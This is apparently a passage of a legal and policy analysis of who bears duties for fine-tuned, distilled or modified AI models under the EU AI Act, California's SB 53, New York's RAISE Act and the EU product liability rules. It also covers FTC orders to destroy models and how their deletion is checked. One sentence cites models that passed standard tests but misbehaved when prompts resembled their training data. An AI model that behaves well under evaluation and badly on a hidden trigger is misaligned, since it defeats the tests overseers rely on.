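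An examiner could instead measure the change in risk or ability directly, by giving the original and modified models the same tests of dangerous knowledge and refusals. The modifier would take on duties if the results differed by more than a set margin. This rule would cover a cheap but dangerous change and exempt a company that spent heavily on teaching a model Finnish.

It would also be much harder to run. With around 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, no regulator could test them all, and a hobbyist could hardly test a model alone. Tests can also miss problems, as with Dubiński and colleagues' models, which passed the standard questions and misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data. Someone would also have to set the margin, which METR found the hardest part of OpenAI's gpt-oss assessment to pin down.

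The guidelines leave some room for such a test, because the basic criterion is a significant change and the one-third figure is only an indication of it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that factors other than computation could also make a change significant. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more simply, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's computation. A company that relied on that sentence would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission later held it responsible for a much smaller change.

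The guidelines also don't say whether small changes count together towards the one-third threshold. If they do, a company that retrains a model every month might pass it after several years. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case the Commission counts changes cumulatively.

### Responsibility below the line

If the modifier isn't a provider, it is unclear who, if anyone, must document the modified model. According to Orrick, neither the Act nor the guidelines cover this. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes it didn't make. There may be an exception when a company sells the modified model under its own name or trademark, because general EU product rules treat such a company as the manufacturer. Llama's naming rule complicates this, since a compliant derivative's name starts with Meta's trademark and often includes the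 modifier's name after it.

It is hard to see how the original provider of an open-weight model could carry out this responsibility. Modifiers have no duty under the Act to tell the provider what they have changed, and Meta doesn't know who most of them are. Orrick suggests that providers write the missing duties into their contracts, requiring customers to report modifications, allow audits, pay for updated documentation and cover any fines that result from their changes.

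Such terms suit a commercial deal between two companies, but the developer of an open model who uses them could lose an exemption under the EU AI Act. The Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties, provided that the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions but rules out licences that restrict use based on the number of users. Meta's clause on 700 million users therefore appears to disqualify Llama. The 405B model would not qualify under any licence, because its training computation puts it in the systemic-risk class.

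For hosted fine-tuning, the Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model on a customer's examples and keeps the weights, this factor suggests that OpenAI made the modification. The original developer's own changes never create a new model, however large they are. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to other companies, so a developer's own fine-tuned versions fall under the duties it already has for the original. If a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider, even if it hasn't changed the weights.

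These duties are owed to regulators. A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for victims and uses something close to the risk test that the guidelines lack. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

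Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model to give diet advice, accidentally weakens its refusals and sells it as an app. If the app tells a diabetic customer to stop taking insulin, the company could be liable even if it trained the model on only a few thousand examples, because the directive sets no minimum amount of computation for liability. A hobbyist who gives the same model away would probably be exempt, because the directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

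The United States has no equivalent federal law. An injured person there would mostly have to rely on state law about negligence and defective products, which judges developed for other kinds of goods.

### How California and New York define a developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

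The law defines a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and then 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, its total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold and the law applies. If another company downloads the model and does the reinforcement learning instead, the total is the same, but neither company has used 10²⁶ operations itself, so on a plain reading the law would apply to neither. A customer who fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens would be even further below the threshold.

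New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version also set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, for models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, but it added a rule for distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. This would have covered a distilled model that had nearly the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company with a single distilled model would have been exempt.

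| Rule | Who has the duties | Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | The original provider, and a modifier that uses over a third of the original computation | Far below the line | The provider's own count as the same model |
| California's SB 53 | A developer that itself uses over 10²⁶ operations on a model | Not covered | No special rule |
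| New York's bill as passed in June 2025 | A developer that has spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Not covered | Covered above $5 million, if the teacher is a frontier model |

The governor signed the New York bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it more like California's law. Companies should therefore use the amended definitions rather than the 2025 wording in the table. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

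Llama 3.1 405B was trained using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below the thresholds set by the two US states.

### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC looks at how a company obtained its data. A company that got data by deceiving people or breaking a privacy law would keep much of the benefit if it could keep a model trained on that data. The FTC has therefore obtained orders that require companies to delete the models along with the data.

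Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged in 2021 that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also extracted millions of faces from users' photos to train face recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face data it had derived without users' consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

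The case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, concerned Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that the company had collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying their parents or getting parental consent. In 2022 WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms developed with it.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged thousands of customers. The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them.

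| Company | Data behind the order | Models the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Faces from users' photos | Any developed wholly or partly with the users' biometric information |
| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Personal data from children under 13 | Any developed wholly or partly with the children's data |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Images from face recognition in stores | Any derived wholly or partly from the images, including those held by third parties |

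None of these orders uses the word "derivative" as AI developers do, but the phrase "in whole or in part" is broad. Suppose Everalbum had trained a model on users' photos and then fine-tuned a copy on pictures it had bought legally. The copy's weights would still have come partly from the users' photos, so the order would almost certainly have covered it. It is less clear whether the order would have covered a distilled student model, which might have learned only from the first model's answers. The FTC could still argue that Everalbum had used the photos to develop it.

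The wording also means the share of unlawful data doesn't matter. A company can't comply by adjusting the weights until the model seems to have forgotten the data, as in approximate unlearning. It has to destroy the model, although it may train a new one on the remaining data. This is affordable for a small face recognition model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, it could mean losing a training run worth about $61 million because a small part of the data was unlawful, and a judge might find that excessive. All three companies settled, so none of these cases tested whether the FTC could win such an order against a company that fought it.

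Private lawsuits can end without the developer having to delete its models. Jewitt and colleagues report that Anthropic's settlement with authors won approval in July 2026. The settlement required the company to destroy its pirated copies of the books but not the models it had trained.

A deletion order binds the company and those working with it, so copies held by anyone else are harder to get deleted. Everalbum had business customers for its face recognition, but the deletion terms in its order covered only what Everalbum itself held. Rite Aid's order also required the company to direct third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. That works when the company knows who those third parties are. A company that had published its weights on Hugging Face could take the page down, but it would have no list of the people who had downloaded them.

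### How the FTC checks that a model is gone

The FTC relies mainly on the company's own statement that it has deleted a model. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Orders of this kind also require compliance reports and records, and they let FTC staff request documents and interview employees. Violations can bring civil penalties of more than $50,000 each or, if a court issued the order, a finding of contempt. Rite Aid also had to get outside assessments, but these covered its information security programme and were not searches of its computers for old models.

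These methods work best against a company with many employees who might report a false statement. They are weaker against a copy on a private disk, or a derivative that someone has renamed and retrained. A provenance test could expose such a derivative, but the examiner would need to compare it with the original weights, which the deletion order requires the company to destroy.

A regulator could get around this by recording a fingerprint before the deletion. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool stores summary statistics and samples of a model's weights in about 1.5 megabytes, which is too little to run the model but enough to compare it with a suspect model later. The FTC would have to require this in the order, because the fingerprint can't be taken after the company has deleted the weights.
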